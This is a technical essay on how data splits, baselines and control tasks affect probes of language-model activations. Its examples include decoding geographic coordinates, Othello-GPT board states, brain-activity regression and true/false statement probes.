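A linear probe could fail on longitude in the same way even if the model represented the globe perfectly, so the longitude result does not show that the model lacks a map. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the middle of the Pacific, and Fiji has islands on both sides of the jump. In Barenholtz's test, the median longitude error for Oceania on Pythia-2.8B was 181 degrees. Two places can be at most 180 degrees of longitude apart, so the test must have subtracted longitudes as ordinary numbers.

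A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose the activations for places along the equator contain the sine and cosine of their longitude, so the places form an exact circle. If a probe learns from places spread evenly between 20° W and 160° E, ordinary least squares gives

$$\hat{\lambda} = 70^\circ + 73^\circ \sin(\lambda - 70^\circ)$$

where λ is the true longitude. Within the training range, this has an R² of nearly 0.99. For a place at 95° W it predicts 51° E, an error of 146 degrees. That is close to the error measured for the Americas, although this imaginary model's map of the equator is flawless. The probe fails because a straight line through one half of a circle points the wrong way on the other half.

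Unlike longitude, latitude never jumps, and on a globe it depends only on the height above or below the plane of the equator. The relation is mildly curved, so a line fitted between 45° S and 45° N would place a town at 60° N about 7 degrees too far south. The errors of 34 degrees for Europe and 54 for Oceania are far too large to come from this curvature.

Europe provides the clearest evidence against coordinates shared across continents. Canada and the United States cover all of Europe's latitudes, so the probe's training data included thousands of places equally far north. If one direction in the activations corresponded to "further north" on every continent and the probe had used it, the probe would have predicted latitudes near 50° N for European places. Instead, its error was about as large as if it had guessed the training mean.

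Even this result shows only that the probe did not find a direction that predicts latitude on all five continents. The training data also contain features for individual countries, which may predict latitude on the four training continents better than a weaker direction that works on all five. Ridge regression is fitted only to those four, so it does not favor the direction that would also work on the fifth. Barenholtz also chose the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which may have added to the error.

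### Decoding a globe in three dimensions

Researchers can avoid the jump in longitude by using different targets. A place with latitude φ and longitude λ has the following position on a globe with radius 1:

$$x = \cos\varphi\cos\lambda, \qquad y = \cos\varphi\sin\lambda, \qquad z = \sin\varphi$$

A forum post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, used these three coordinates as targets for linear probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The probes used Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and activations from 70% of the model's depth. The true and predicted points were on average 535 miles (about 860 km) apart, measured in a straight line through the Earth. The post concludes that language models contain "a pretty good linear representation of a globe".

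The test used a random 20% of the places, so it shows only that position on a globe is decodable. The post also left out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model did not name their country correctly. That left the places that a probe could locate fairly well from country features alone. A commenter objected that much simpler models would probably give similar results, since nearby places tend to appear together in text.

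The post also decoded latitude and longitude well from the same model. But latitude and longitude are not linear functions of three-dimensional position on a globe, so linear probes can't recover both sets of coordinates exactly across the whole world unless the model stores them separately. Under a random split, both probes can succeed even if the model stores neither set.

A block holdout would be a much better test with three-dimensional targets. If researchers left out the Americas, the probe would still have to extrapolate. A town at 40° N, 95° W has a *y* of −0.76, while nearly all the training places have values above −0.4. But the probe could now extrapolate correctly if the model represented the globe linearly. Converting one set of three coordinates into another takes only twelve numbers, and the probe could learn them from the more than 22,000 places on the other continents. Finding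 the right three directions among thousands would be harder.

Researchers could score each prediction *p* by its angle from the true position *u*, as seen from the centre of the Earth:

$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{p \cdot u}{\|p\|}\right)$$

Random directions would be off by 90 degrees on average. A stricter comparison is the angle between the held-out places and other places that share their language. Mexico City is about 80 degrees from Madrid, so a probe that confused Mexican towns with Spanish ones would still beat chance. Errors far below 80 degrees would be strong evidence for shared coordinates, because features learned from Spain could not place Mexico across the Atlantic. Large errors would count against a linear globe, since researchers could no longer attribute them to the jump in longitude, but they would not rule out a map that is distorted or curved in some other way.

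Some evidence suggests that embeddings do not break at 180 degrees longitude. Feuerstein and colleagues divided populated places into three arcs by longitude and ranked the places in each by their embeddings from a Google model. The rank correlation with the true order (Kendall's τ) was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.85 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. The team suggests that the model may represent longitude as a circle. However, they ranked each arc separately and included the country in each place name, so the result does not show that the three arcs connect in the embeddings.

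### Newer models and the missing buffered test

Some studies have looked for maps in newer or larger models, but none appears to repeat these holdouts. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded the positions of objects in the night sky from open models with about 100 billion parameters. In leave-one-out tests, R² reached 0.65–0.85, and the median angular error was as low as 12–21 degrees. They also checked that the result was not a by-product of a flat map. The study is a useful precedent for decoding a globe because its target is a sphere. But leave-one-out testing normally removes only the object being tested, so its neighbours in the sky remain in the training data.

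In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) held out areas, but not for their probe. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe the surroundings of locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings. They divided each city into a grid and held out a fifth of the cells, which were about 500 metres wide in Los Angeles and just over a kilometre wide in London. In London's held-out cells, Gemma's descriptions scored 0.56 for similarity to the real ones when the model received the coordinates as text, compared with 0.53 for descriptions copied from the four nearest training locations.

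The team also grouped the test locations by distance from the nearest training location. Scores for copying fell sharply beyond about 200 metres, while the models' scores mostly fell more slowly. This resembles the curve from a buffered test, but it measures the text that specially trained models write rather than how well a probe can read their activations.

Chu and colleagues trained a probe to predict each description's coordinates from its activations. They randomly split the descriptions from the training cells into training and test sets. A listing can have several descriptions with the same coordinates, so some may end up in the training set and others in the test set. The probe's errors therefore show how well it can locate descriptions from areas it has already seen.

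No published study appears to have run a buffered test on a language-model probe. The continent and period holdouts also have not been run on models larger than Llama-2-7B, and Barenholtz acknowledges that larger models may generalise better. Gurnee and Tegmark's comparison of model sizes offers little guidance, since it covers only one family of models from 2023 and its held-out blocks have close neighbours in the training data. It is unknown how well probes on current frontier models would predict an unseen continent or period.

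## The same problem in games, sequences and paired statements

Probes on games, texts and biological sequences need the same precaution that ecologists take with groups and related species. Positions from the same board game, sentences from the same document and proteins from the same family tend to have similar activations and labels, so a probe can do well on a random split by recognising near-duplicates. Researchers can instead hold out whole games, documents or families, although some links between training and test items usually remain.

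| Items | Why they are alike | What to hold out | Links that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions in a board game | One move separates each position from the next | The game | Common openings, move number |
| Brain scans or sound samples | The signal changes slowly | The recording, or a whole passage within it | Position in the passage |
| Sentences in a document | They share a topic, and activations reflect earlier sentences | The document | Other documents on the topic |
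| Nodes on a street map | Routes connect adjacent nodes | The node, and preferably its surroundings | Neighbouring areas |
| Proteins | They descend from a common ancestor | The family | Distant relatives |
| True and false statements | They are about the same thing | Everything said about that thing | Wording |

### Successive positions in an Othello game

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the other colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a language model given only lists of moves would keep track of the board. They trained a small model, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists with legal moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes on its activations, which are vectors of 512 numbers,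 to predict whether each square was empty, black or white.

Successive positions in a game of Othello are near-duplicates. Even if a move flips five discs, 58 of the 64 squares stay the same. The activations are likely to be similar because the model's input differs only by the last move. Li and colleagues split pairs of activations and square states at random, with 80% for training, and do not mention keeping games together. Under such a split, about 96% of test positions have at least one adjacent position from the same game in the training set. A probe that matched a test position to this neighbour and copied its board would get about 90% of the squares right.

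The random split doesn't seem to have raised the scores much. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested probes on 1,000 games held out of probe training. Their best nonlinear probe for black, white and empty squares was 98.7% accurate, compared with 98.3% for the best one under the random split.

The amount of training data probably explains why. A probe can exploit near-duplicates only if it has enough weights to store something about individual games. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes with 1,536 weights per square on up to 3.5 million games. The place probes had about 4,100 weights per coordinate and fewer than 32,000 training names, so they had far more capacity, relative to their data, to learn local patterns.

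Holding out whole games for testing does not keep their opening moves out of the training data, because there are only 12 ways to play the first two moves and 244 ways to play the first four. Li and colleagues ran a stricter test on the language model itself. They picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new model on the rest. When tested on ordinary games, the new model chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original. This rules out memorised games as the explanation for its legal moves, but it doesn't test whether a probe works on an unfamiliar part of the game.

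### How far disc placement goes without flips

Even when researchers hold out whole games, a probe may succeed because the list of moves directly shows which squares have discs and who placed them. Only the flips require further computation. In October 2026, Garg measured how much of the board one can predict without computing the flips. This serves as a floor for the probes, meaning a score reachable from simple inputs without the model's activations.

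Garg generated 1,000 games of random legal moves and took eight positions from each. The split was by game, with 60% of games for fitting, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. Splitting by game matters more here than in the earlier studies because there are only hundreds of training games. If Garg had trained on a random 80% of positions, a typical test position would have had five or six others from its own game in the training set.

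The table gives the share of squares that each predictor got right. In the last column, a disc is labeled "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "theirs" otherwise.

| Predictor | Black, white or empty | Mine, theirs or empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common state | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.66 |
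| The same, plus who placed each disc, without flips | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Nonlinear probe on activations | 0.89 | 0.98 |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a predictor that ignores every flip, which scores 0.80. The comparison is slightly unfair because that predictor is nonlinear, but a linear one with the same information still reaches 0.76. The probe's score is also close to what it would get by finding the empty squares and guessing the colours at random. About 46% of squares are empty, so if the probe identifies all of them, its score means it gets the colour right on only about 53% of the discs, which is close to chance.

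The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs", by contrast, gets nearly everything right. Knowing whose turn it is makes these labels equivalent to "black" and "white", but a linear probe can't combine the turn with whether a piece is "mine". The direction in the activations for "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next, so its relation to black averages out over a game. The score of 0.74 is therefore not evidence for or against the model representing a board.

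Garg also combined the placement information with the activations in a linear probe. For black and white, adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001. For "mine" and "theirs", it raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.99. This is strong evidence that the activations encode the result of the flips. The probe was tested on games it wasn't trained on, so the gain can't come from training and test positions sharing a game.

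This shows that the current board is decodable, in the terms used for maps. There is also good evidence that the model uses this information. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's directions to the activations to change a square from "theirs" to "mine", then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 when the activations were left unchanged. When they erased a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

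Board tracking may not explain all of the model's moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could decode the whole board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are left, although changing the board represented in the activations still changed the model's predictions late in the game.

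None of these tests addresses shared coordinates. The probes have separate weights for every square, so they would work equally well if the model stored the states of the 64 squares without any spatial arrangement. The Othello result is much stronger evidence than the results for world places that a model computes something beyond its input, but it provides little evidence about whether models arrange places on a map. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) lists similar studies of chess, draughts and mazes, where researchers also have to choose how to split the data and which simple predictors to use.

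### Predicting brain activity from language models

Neuroscientists use the same kind of regression to compare language models with the brain. They give a model the text that a person read or heard, and train a linear regression to predict the person's brain activity from the model's activations. In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models this way on three datasets. GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, did best and accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. Schrimpf's team took the results as evidence that the brain, like these models, is built to predict upcoming words.

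In that dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Researchers recorded one scan per sentence. Scans taken a few seconds apart are similar partly because of slow changes unrelated to the text. The original analysis shuffled the sentences before splitting them into training and test sets, so a test sentence usually had others from its own passage in the training set.

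Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a baseline that uses no linguistic information. It represents each sentence as a vector with one entry for every sentence in the dataset. The largest entry marks the sentence itself, smaller ones mark its neighbours in the passage, and the entries for sentences in other passages are zero. The vectors therefore encode only which sentences are near each other in a passage.

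With shuffled sentences, this baseline predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. When the researchers held out whole passages, the baseline had to fail, just as a separate feature for each country fails on a new country.

The new split also changed which layers of GPT2-XL best predicted brain activity, from the early and late layers with shuffled sentences to the middle layers with whole passages held out. Across layers, the scores from the two splits were negatively correlated, at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A shuffled split therefore inflates some scores more than others, so researchers can't rely on it even to compare layers or models.

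*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to many more language models. With shuffled data, the baseline accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the passage dataset and nearly all of it in an fMRI dataset of spoken stories. The share was lower, but still above 50%, in recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Feghhi and colleagues had suggested that these signals are less autocorrelated than fMRI.

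The team then revisited the claim that models which predict words better also predict the brain better. Among models that process words in context, the correlation between the two abilities was significant in 6 of 12 tests with shuffled data. It was not significant in any of the three datasets when the team held out continuous stretches of data and used the best way of extracting activations from each model.

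#### Harder topics or fewer neighbours?

Autocorrelation may not explain the whole drop in scores. Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, found a brain-prediction score of about 0.35 when they divided the passage data by sentence and about 0.10 when they divided it by passage. They offer three possible explanations: the scans are autocorrelated; the model's input includes earlier sentences in the passage, so its activations for one sentence also contain information about others; and a new passage may be about an unfamiliar topic, which would make the test harder.

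To test whether context from earlier sentences explained the score, Kauf and colleagues had the model read each sentence alone. The score under the sentence split was still about 0.26, so shared context was probably not the main cause. They could not separate autocorrelation from the difficulty of new topics.

The dataset has several passages on each topic, so Hadidi and colleagues reduced the topic problem by holding out whole passages while keeping others on the same topic in training. This resembles the ecologists' advice to give each fold a similar mix of conditions. The language-free baseline still fell to zero, as it must, while GPT2-XL scored lower than before but remained significantly better than the baseline.

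#### How far the criticism extends

Samuel Nastase reviewed an earlier version of the 2026 paper and agreed that researchers should basically never shuffle such data, but he warned against dismissing the whole field. In *Open reviews* (2025), he points out that many laboratories already held out continuous stretches or entire stories, and that larger studies had also found the link between word prediction and brain prediction. One of those studies had fMRI data from 100 people, while the 2026 paper's datasets had at most ten each. The published paper limits its conclusions accordingly. Of the 28 studies it reviewed that used other datasets, only one had shuffled its data. Of eight studies that shuffled, only one clearly said so.

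Nastase also recommends stricter tests than holding out continuous stretches, such as testing on words that never occur in the training data or on data from other people's brains. The team had also introduced a smaller leak by rescaling its predictors with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, including the test items. Nastase suggests calculating these values from the training data alone.

### Position in a sequence, and nodes on a street map

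Even when whole passages are held out, training and test passages share an order, since each has a first sentence, a second and so on. Hadidi and colleagues found that simple measures of position and word rate, along with static embeddings in the passage dataset, accounted for more than 80% of what GPT2-XL explained in each dataset, even with continuous stretches held out. Position may matter to the brain because meaning builds up over a sentence. But researchers can't tell from the score alone whether a model matches the brain's processing of language or only the position of each word.

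An experiment published online in 2026 shows the same difficulty in toy language models with 0.27 million to 13 million parameters. The models learned from sequences in seven domains, including Othello, Bach's music, aircraft flights, street routes and requests to a NASA web server. The test held out whole pieces, flights, mazes or web sessions, and for street routes it held out nodes. The results, averaged over five training runs, show what can go wrong with such probes but are weak evidence about large language models.

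For the web server, the target was the number of large responses so far in a session. This count can only rise, so a probe can partly predict it from a request's position in the session. Holding out sessions doesn't prevent this, because the fifth request in a training session and the fifth in a test session have the same position. A probe on the trained model was 0.29 more accurate than one on an untrained model. Controlling for position reduced this gap to 0.22, so position explained about a quarter of it.

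The experiment also trained models on shuffled data. One version shuffled the items within each sequence, and another shuffled them across all sequences. Replacing a flight model's activations with those from another flight changed its predictions in the expected direction by 0.47 when the model was trained on real data, 0.31 when the data was shuffled within sequences and 0.00 when it was shuffled across them. About two-thirds of the effect therefore remained when the model could learn only which readings occur together.

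A probe predicted which grid cell a node was in on street maps of London, Manhattan and Boston. Its accuracy was 0.51 to 0.55 higher on trained models than on untrained ones, and only 0.01 higher when the training data had been mixed across all routes. But much of the information was already in each node's fixed vector, before the model had processed any context. Swapping those vectors alone produced 0.74 of the full effect of 0.94 on the model's predictions. Nodes that are close together often occur in the same routes, which is enough to give them similar vectors.

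To test for a map with shared coordinates, researchers would have to hold out a whole district instead of single nodes. They would also have to train the probe to predict coordinates instead of grid cells, since a grid-cell classifier can't predict a cell that was absent from its training data.

### Proteins from the same family

Biological sequences are related by descent. Two proteins with a recent common ancestor have similar amino acid sequences and usually fold into nearly the same shape. Garg cites the claim that protein language models encode structure as an example of a scientific conclusion that rests on probes and similar methods. Such a conclusion depends on how researchers divide the proteins between training and test sets.

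Suppose a protein family has five members in the dataset and researchers hold out a fifth of all proteins at random. A test protein from that family has a 99.8% chance of having at least one relative in the training set. A probe could predict its shape by recognising the relative, even if the activations contained no information about how chains fold. To reduce this problem, researchers can group proteins by sequence similarity and keep each group entirely in the training set or the test set. Distant relatives may still share a shape even when few of their amino acids match, so testing a claim about folding in general requires holding out whole families or even larger groups.

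### When related items lower the score

In all these cases, related items have similar labels, so a random split tends to raise the score. When related items have opposite labels, a random split can push the score below chance. Datasets of true and false statements often contain such pairs. For example, "The city of Lodz is in Poland" may appear alongside a false statement that places Lodz in another country.

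Suppose every city has one true and one false statement, and a random split puts a share *q* of the statements in training. A probe that knows nothing about truth may still recognise the city and repeat the label it saw. If it does this for a share *m* of the test statements whose partner is in training, and otherwise guesses, its expected accuracy is approximately

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 - qm}{2}$$

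When 80% of the statements are used for training, a probe that always repeats a city's label from training, and guesses if there is none, is right only 10% of the time. If it repeats the label for only a tenth of the paired statements and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 46%. Keeping both statements about a city on the same side of the split returns the expected accuracy to 50%.

Larger groups can have the same effect if their labels are balanced. Suppose a dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false. If researchers hold out one true statement, four true and five false ones remain, so a probe that has learned only the most common label for India will predict "false". The prediction is wrong whichever statement they hold out, so the probe's leave-one-out accuracy is zero.

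Garg trained predictors on the wording of true and false statements collected by Marks and Tegmark, without using a language model. On a random split, accuracy was 0.46 for statements about cities and 0.45 for their negated versions. These scores are weak evidence for the explanation because their 95% confidence intervals reach 0.5.

The negated set repeats every statement about a city with "not" inserted, which reverses its label. Garg trained a predictor on the original statements and tested it on the negated ones, where it scored 0.35 (interval 0.32 to 0.37). It had memorised pairs of cities and countries, and every memorised pair now had the opposite label. A linear predictor, which had memorised less, scored 0.47.

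In the same test, published probes scored 0.75 on Llama-2-13B and 0.37 on Llama-2-70B. The larger model may still have information about truth. Its probe may have found a direction that indicates whether a city and a country belong together, which matches truth in the original statements and contradicts it in the negated ones. Researchers could distinguish this from memorised pairs by training on some cities and testing on negated statements about others. The memorising predictor should then score about 0.5, while a probe that detects matching pairs should still score below 0.5.

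Training on both kinds of statement can also improve such a probe, because matching pairs then no longer predict the label. Probes trained on the original and negated city statements together and tested on negated Spanish–English translations had an accuracy of 0.96 for the 13B model and 0.99 for the 70B model. Garg's wording predictor scored 0.50 with the same training and test sets.

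## Baselines without a map and artificial maps

A split controls only how far the test items lie from the training items. Researchers have to train the same kind of probe on a much simpler input, such as the spelling of a name, to see how well it scores on the same items. They also need to train one to predict an artificial map, an invented target that varies smoothly over the globe, to see whether it does equally well.

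### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. Let *T* be the target, *O* a simple input that the researcher chooses in advance, such as the letters of a name, and *I* everything the language model receives. If a predictor may use only an input *S*, the highest R² it can reach is

$$\rho_S^2 = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[T \mid S])}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

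Here E[*T* | *S*] is the average target among all items with the same *S*, which is the best prediction that *S* allows. The floor is this value for the simple input *O*, and the ceiling is the value for the full input *I*. The difference between them is the headroom. A probe recovers the following share of it:

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

A score of 1 means the probe recovers everything the full input adds to the simple one. A score of 0 means it does no better than the simple input would, and a negative score means it does worse.

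The ceiling matters because a probe's R² can fall when the data become less informative, even if the representation is as good as before. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, then tested them on data in which sampling error made up more of the variation. R² for a probe of the studies' total precision (on a log scale) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's share of the headroom between them rose from 0.78 to 0.82.

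### What spelling alone predicts

For Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, Garg's simple input is the number of times each run of two to four characters appears in a name. Garg trained several predictors on these counts, using the published training and test sets, and kept the one that did best on a validation set. The probe scores in the table are the published ones, except that Garg lists 0.83 instead of 0.84 for historical figures with the 70B model.

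| Dataset | Spelling floor | R², Llama-2-7B | Share of headroom, 7B | R², Llama-2-70B | Share of headroom, 70B | 95% interval of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.59–0.62 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.44–0.48 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.29–0.37 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.59–0.62 |
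| Art and entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.05–0.28 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.43–0.47 |

For places in the world and the United States, a baseline that uses only spelling reaches more than half of the probes' R², but the probes explain most of the variance that spelling does not. For New York, the 70B model's probe score is within the spelling floor's confidence interval and the 7B model's is below it, so neither score is evidence of a map of the city. The floor for songs, films and books is low, possibly because no creator has works in both the training and test sets.

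The shares are approximate. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because there is no way to estimate it. Predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge that the probe's training data can't supply. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes any positive share too low. But a better predictor might extract more information from the spelling, which would make the reported shares too high.

The strict definition also works poorly for spelling. The letters of a name usually determine which place it refers to, so a predictor with unlimited knowledge could find the location from the letters, and the floor would be close to the ceiling. Garg accepts this in principle, but the reported floors measure what a predictor can learn from the names in the training set, so they depend on the number of names and how the researchers split them. Learning that "Iowa's" goes with a certain latitude will help a predictor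 little if the test places are all in Africa. Researchers who hold out regions therefore need to recompute the floor on the new split.

The activations may add information even if a probe on them scores below the floor, because spelling and activations may contain different information about New York. Researchers can check this with conditional probing, as Garg did for Othello, by adding the activations to a probe on the spelling and measuring how much the score rises.

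The result also depends on the choice of simple input. In Othello, for example, disc placement is a much harder baseline to beat than move number. For places, the true country predicts latitude with an R² of 0.96, higher than any published probe's score. Garg therefore advises researchers to choose the simple input before they see the probe scores, and to report results for a series of increasingly rich inputs if there is no obvious choice. Even a basic input is sometimes enough to account for a result. Published probes on Llama-2-Chat predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98, but a classifier that used only the words and letters of the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98.

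### Static embeddings of names

Barenholtz used a stronger baseline, static embeddings, which unlike spelling reflect how people write about a place. Barenholtz represented each name by averaging the fixed vectors of its words, which gives 300 numbers that don't encode word order. Ridge probes on three widely used sets of embeddings reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for world coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

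Llama-2-7B does much better, with 0.88 and 0.78, and most of its advantage comes from how its layers process the name. The vectors that enter the first layer, averaged over all the tokens of a name, score 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death, about the same as static embeddings. The size of the activations doesn't explain the advantage, since the scores fell only to 0.86, 0.87 and 0.76 when Barenholtz reduced the activations to 300 numbers.

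Yet much of the information the probe uses is also in the static embeddings. Barenholtz predicted the activations from the static embeddings with a linear regression and subtracted the prediction. This removed a third or less of the variance in the activations, but R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference. The activations and the static embeddings both contain information about which country a place is in, so country membership may explain much of the overlap.

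### Entity vectors

An average of word vectors can't resolve ambiguous names, because "San" and "José" have the same vectors whether the name refers to the city in Costa Rica or the one in California. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Training adjusts each article's vector to predict both the words around links to the article and the articles it is linked with. The table compares the representations on the places and people that have such a vector.

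| Representation | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

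For year of death, the difference in R² between entity vectors and Llama-2-7B is within the margin of error. For places, Llama-2-7B is clearly better, and its median error is less than a third of the entity vectors'. The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R² for coordinates, but their median error is twice as large. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia must usually be closer to the right place but occasionally very far off.

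Entity vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, and the entities that have vectors seem to be the easier ones. Llama-2-7B scores about 0.90 for places that have a vector and about 0.70 for those that don't.

The comparison favors the baseline in two ways. Barenholtz gives it the correct article for each name, whereas a language model must identify the place or person from the name alone. The baseline's vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the datasets. Barenholtz acknowledges both advantages and presents the result as an existence proof that, once the right article is known, fixed associations are enough for most of the probe's performance.

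Despite the advantage, the existence proof still shows that an R² of 0.79 is possible without any computation over context, so a score at that level is not evidence of anything more. It doesn't show that language models reach their scores the same way, or explain Llama-2-7B's smaller errors. Researchers could make the comparison fairer by using only names that refer to a single well-known place.

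### Whether word associations are already a map

A second objection is that static vectors may themselves contain a map. Writers often mention nearby places together, and Wikipedia articles usually link to neighbouring towns and the surrounding region. Barenholtz cites a 2009 study by Louwerse and Zwaan, who recovered the relative locations of cities from word statistics. If texts contain the world's geography, a compressed record of them could too. Static vectors could then match a language model's score even if the model has a map, and the match would show where that map comes from.

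Some of the associations are clearly not geographical, however. Places whose names are more similar to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" tend to lie further east, and those more similar to "ucla" and "purdue" tend to lie further west. A probe can use these similarities to estimate longitude, but the words themselves only reflect British spelling or name American universities, and the probe learns how they relate to longitude from its training labels.

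Holding out regions tests the objection more directly. When Barenholtz left out one continent at a time, the static entity vectors had an R² of −0.03 for latitude and −0.68 for longitude, compared with −0.22 and −0.64 for Llama-2-7B. Neither result supports shared coordinates, although the jump in longitude at 180 degrees affects both. The static vectors therefore provide no better evidence of a linear map than the language model does.

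With periods held out, the entity vectors scored −0.27 and Llama-2-7B scored 0.19, although the two are nearly level on the default split. The comparison is rough because so many historical figures have no entity vector, but it suggests that a random split can hide a real advantage of the language model. Filling gaps probably doesn't account for most of that advantage, because a simple average of GloVe word vectors can also bridge a 200-year gap with about its usual error. GloVe's median errors for the three middle periods were 156 to 183 years, compared with 174 years under random folds.

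### Control tasks with random labels

Baselines change the probe's input, but researchers can also keep the activations as input and change the target. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were concerned that a flexible probe might learn a task on its own, in which case its accuracy would reflect the probe more than the language model.

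Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task is its *selectivity*. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real task and 92.8% on the control task. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points because it was much better than the linear probe at memorising the random tags.

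This method can't detect autocorrelation. It works because most of the test words also occur in the training data, and Hewitt and Liang note that a probe can do no better than chance on the others. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related criticism, that the best model for a control task memorises the words and guesses the most frequent tag for new ones. In a dataset of places, each name normally occurs only once, so the test names are all new.

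If researchers give each place a random latitude, or shuffle the real latitudes, neighbouring places no longer have similar values. The probe can't interpolate, so its R² on the control task is about zero whatever the activations contain, and its selectivity roughly equals its original score. A probe can therefore pass this test with maximum selectivity even if all its success comes from nearby training examples.

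*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still describes the method as using random labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control labels that keep more of the structure. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning leads to the right answer when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among those activations. All 50 probes at the layers used for the main results did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

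Researchers could similarly give each country a random number and train a probe to predict that number for every place in the country. If R² were nearly as high as for latitude, the latitude score would be weak evidence of anything beyond country membership. But neighbouring countries have similar latitudes, and random numbers don't preserve that similarity. To preserve it, researchers need an artificial target that varies as smoothly as the real one.

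### Surrogate maps

Neuroscientists call such targets surrogate maps. They often compare two maps of the brain's surface, for example its thickness and the activity of a gene, which can look related by chance because both vary smoothly. Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020), in *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, generated unrelated random maps with about the same autocorrelation as a real one and tested pairs of them for correlation. The standard test treated almost 30,000 points on the brain as independent observations, and 91% of the pairs had a statistically significant correlation at the 5% level.

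Their method makes a surrogate of a real map *x* in five steps:

1. Shuffle the values of *x* among the locations, which destroys the autocorrelation.
2. Replace each value with a weighted average over the *k* nearest locations, giving closer ones more weight. Call the result *x′*.
3. Compute the semivariograms of *x* and *x′*, and find the numbers α and β for which βγ(*x′*) + α comes closest to γ(*x*).
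4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several values of *k* and keep the one with the best fit.
5. Rescale the smoothed map and add independent normal noise *z*:

$$\hat{x} = |\beta|^{1/2} x' + |\alpha|^{1/2} z$$

Smoothing determines how far similarity extends, β adjusts the size of the variation, and α adds differences between immediate neighbours. The researchers repeat these steps with a new shuffle for each surrogate, then calculate how often a surrogate does at least as well as the real map.

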